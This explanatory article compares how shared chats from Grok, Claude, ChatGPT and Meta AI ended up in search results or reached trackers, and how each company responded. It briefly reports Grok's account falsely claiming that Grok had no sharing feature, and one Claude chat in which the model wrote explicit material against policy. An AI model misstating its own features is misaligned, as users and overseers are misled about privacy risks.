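Meta went further than either company by giving its Meta AI app a "Post to feed" button that published a chat to a public feed inside the app. Willison admired the wording beside the button, which said anyone could see the post, but people still published humiliating conversations. However, he took his screenshot in August 2025, and Meta may have rewritten the text after the first complaints in June. Meta kept the feed, and Martin cites a Business Insider report that Meta still let search engines list shared chats that August.

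### "Grok ftw"

As OpenAI retreated, Grok's account on X claimed that Grok had no such sharing feature, and Musk replied "Grok ftw" ("for the win"). PC Gamer's *Despite Grok's claims to the contrary, over 370,000 xAI conversations* mentions shared Grok chats from 10 August, nine days after the claim, so the claim must date from 1 August. By then X users had been warning for about seven months that Google was indexing Grok chats.

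The claim may have been true in a narrow sense. Grok had no checkbox for adding a chat to search results, because its share button exposed users' chats to search engines without their permission. PC Gamer treats the claim as the chatbot's own answer, and chatbots are often wrong about their own features. Musk had less excuse, because he ran the company and used the answer to promote Grok over ChatGPT, but there is no evidence that he knew it was false.

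### No answer from xAI

xAI did not reply to the detailed request for comment that Forbes sent before publishing its story on 20 August. Two days later, Nolan wrote that xAI had not immediately responded to Fortune either. The BBC approached X, and its article contains no reply.

Martin (2025) returned to the Grok case on 8 September in *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search*, and Nolan did so in July 2026. Neither mentions a statement from xAI, a new warning beside the share button, a noindex rule or a removal of pages. xAI could have made any of these changes without announcing them. Nolan described Grok as affected "in the past", which suggests the problem had ended, but did not say when or how.

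xAI comes closest to an explanation on its consumer help page, where it calls the link created by the share button a "public share link" and notes that a search engine may index the link if the user posts it on social media (xAI, 2025). The page is dated 12 May 2025, three months before the Forbes story, but xAI may have edited the text without changing the date. It is therefore unclear whether the note was an early warning or a later fix.

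Even if the note was there in August, it would have misled Nathan Lambert, because its example implies that a shared link ends up in Google only if someone posts it publicly, and he shared his summary with his team. To see the note, he would also have had to look up a help page before pressing an ordinary button.

### What removing a link does

The same page says users can undo sharing by logging in, opening grok.com/share-links and clicking "Remove" beside a link, which should then no longer open the chat. They can remove one link or all of them. xAI separately explains how to delete a conversation from an account, which can take up to 30 days, but does not say whether deletion also disables shared links to it.

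Removing a link affects only xAI's website. The Internet Archive keeps copies of chats on its own servers, including Grok chats, according to 404 Media. Anyone who opened the page could also have saved the text or taken a screenshot. The user would have to ask everyone who has a copy to delete it, and usually cannot know who they are.

The remedy doesn't help people who don't know their chats are public. The page also requires a login, so people who used Grok without an account can't use it.

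### Open addresses and trackers

People who used Grok without an account may have been the most exposed, judging by LeakyLM, a study from the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks. LeakyLM examined how Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity pass data to other companies' trackers. It found that anyone with the address of a Grok chat held without an account could read the chat, and that the user could not prevent this. Chats in paid accounts were also open by default, but users could restrict them. For free accounts, the study reported an incognito option but did not state the default.

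By the spring of 2026, anyone with the address could read some Grok chats, even if nobody had pressed "share". This did not in itself make the chats appear in search results, but grok.com was sending their addresses to other companies. The researchers saw Google's analytics service receive a chat's address and title whatever the visitor chose in the cookie notice. Meta and TikTok received them if the visitor accepted optional cookies. When a user did share a chat, TikTok's tracker could also collect the exact words of messages. Co-author Guillermo Suárez-Tangil explains in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (6 May 2026) that the tracker took them from the preview text that a web page supplies to social networks.

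The researchers told xAI about their findings and reported that it had not responded. xAI had already become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, and it later changed its name.

IMDEA Networks calls the findings preliminary, and the researchers conceded that they did "not yet have evidence that conversations are read by trackers". In the newsletter post *LeakyLM*, ndurner quotes this admission and argues that the researchers framed their report more dramatically than their best evidence supports. For ChatGPT and Claude, the evidence shows that trackers received addresses, titles and identifying details, but not that they gained access to the chats. The criticism is fair, but it does not help xAI, because ndurner names Grok and some Perplexity settings as the only cases in which a leaked address could amount to access to the conversation.

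A second study, *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), had milder findings about Grok. The researchers typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded what each website sent to other companies. Grok sent an identifier for the chat but not the chat's full address. In the private modes offered by Grok and six other chatbots, the researchers saw no chat content or user identity reach other companies.

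The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Someone who knows how a site builds its addresses may be able to reconstruct a chat's address from its identifier. Jazlan and colleagues also stopped their test after one prompt, while the IMDEA researchers found that grok.com sent one batch of data, including the chat's full address, only after a user's third message. Neither team showed that a tracker company had opened anyone's chat.

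### Claude's chats appeared twice

Anthropic's first case came less than three weeks after the Forbes story about Grok. Martin found that Google had indexed just under 600 shared Claude chats, some of which contained the names and email addresses of companies' staff. Unlike xAI, Anthropic had kept uploaded files private, although Claude's replies sometimes quoted from them. The chats disappeared from Google's results on the day Forbes published its story about Claude.

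Over the last weekend of July 2026, Reddit users found shared Claude chats in Google again. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* counts at least 200, while The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* refers to thousands. Some chats reportedly contained names, home addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. In one chat labelled as shared by Anthropic, Claude had written explicit material that Anthropic's policy forbids.

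Google had also indexed artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) describes business plans and a document on running a clinical trial. TechCrunch found files with the names and phone numbers of primary-school children, according to Search Engine Journal.

Anthropic gave much the same explanation both times: a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can find it. One user whose chat appeared in 2025 told Martin that they had never posted the conversation online. This weakens the suggestion that users were to blame for the exposure, but it doesn't prove Anthropic wrong about how the links spread, because a recipient or a security scanner could have posted them.

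Anthropic's settings also conflicted. WIRED established from an archived copy that the company's robots.txt file had disallowed crawling of shared chats since at least September 2025. That rule kept Google from reading the noindex header that Search Engine Journal found on 27 July 2026. Search Engine Journal could not confirm that the header had been there before the weekend, and The Decoder reported that a noindex tag was apparently missing. Either way, Google had no noindex instruction it could read.

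Anthropic should have learned this from the 2025 case, when the chats reached Google despite the company's efforts to block crawlers. Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and 'Bing'* argues that Anthropic should have prevented indexing from the start and credits it with finally doing so. That credit looks premature, because Search Engine Journal found that the conflict remained after the chats had left Google's results.

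The clean-up was quick but incomplete. By Monday 27 July the chats no longer appeared in Google, but Axios could still find artifacts there that afternoon. WIRED got about 612 results for shared chats on Microsoft's Bing. Nolan found that many of the links still worked for anyone who had them.

Anthropic's undated help page, *Public links for shared chats*, now gives users more information than xAI's. It says that every shared chat carries a noindex instruction and warns that disabling a link does not delete copies. It also directs users to a Google tool that speeds up the removal of outdated results. But it doesn't mention robots.txt, so readers can't tell whether Google can see the noindex instruction.

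Members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans cannot create public links. Only people who sign in can open their shared chats, and anyone outside the organisation needs an emailed invitation. Lambert's summary needed this protection. Individual Claude subscribers don't get it, because Anthropic doesn't let them limit a public link to particular people.

### Defaults mattered more than warnings

| | ChatGPT | Grok | Claude |
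|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about search engines | Yes, under the tick box | None | None in 2025 |
| Default for a shared chat | Not searchable | Searchable | Crawlers blocked, but some chats still indexed |
| Removal | Option withdrawn within two days, then pages removed | None reported | Chats gone from Google by about the day of the first news reports |
| Public explanation | Post by the security chief | None reported | Statements to reporters and a help page |

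xAI comes out worst on every row, though the table can only record what companies did in public.

Of the four, the default probably had the largest effect on how many people were exposed. Google's estimate for Grok was nearly four times the larger figure for ChatGPT, even though Morris reports that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users. Some of the difference has other causes. ChatGPT's option was short-lived, whereas Google had been indexing Grok chats since at least January, and marketers had also added pages on purpose.

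A warning would have helped some Grok users, but what happened with ChatGPT suggests that many would still have been exposed. OpenAI protected people who never read its warning by removing the option to make shared chats appear in Google. Willison thought this was right because the few users who wanted their chats in Google gained much less than the others stood to lose. His argument is stronger for Grok, which had no opt-in checkbox.
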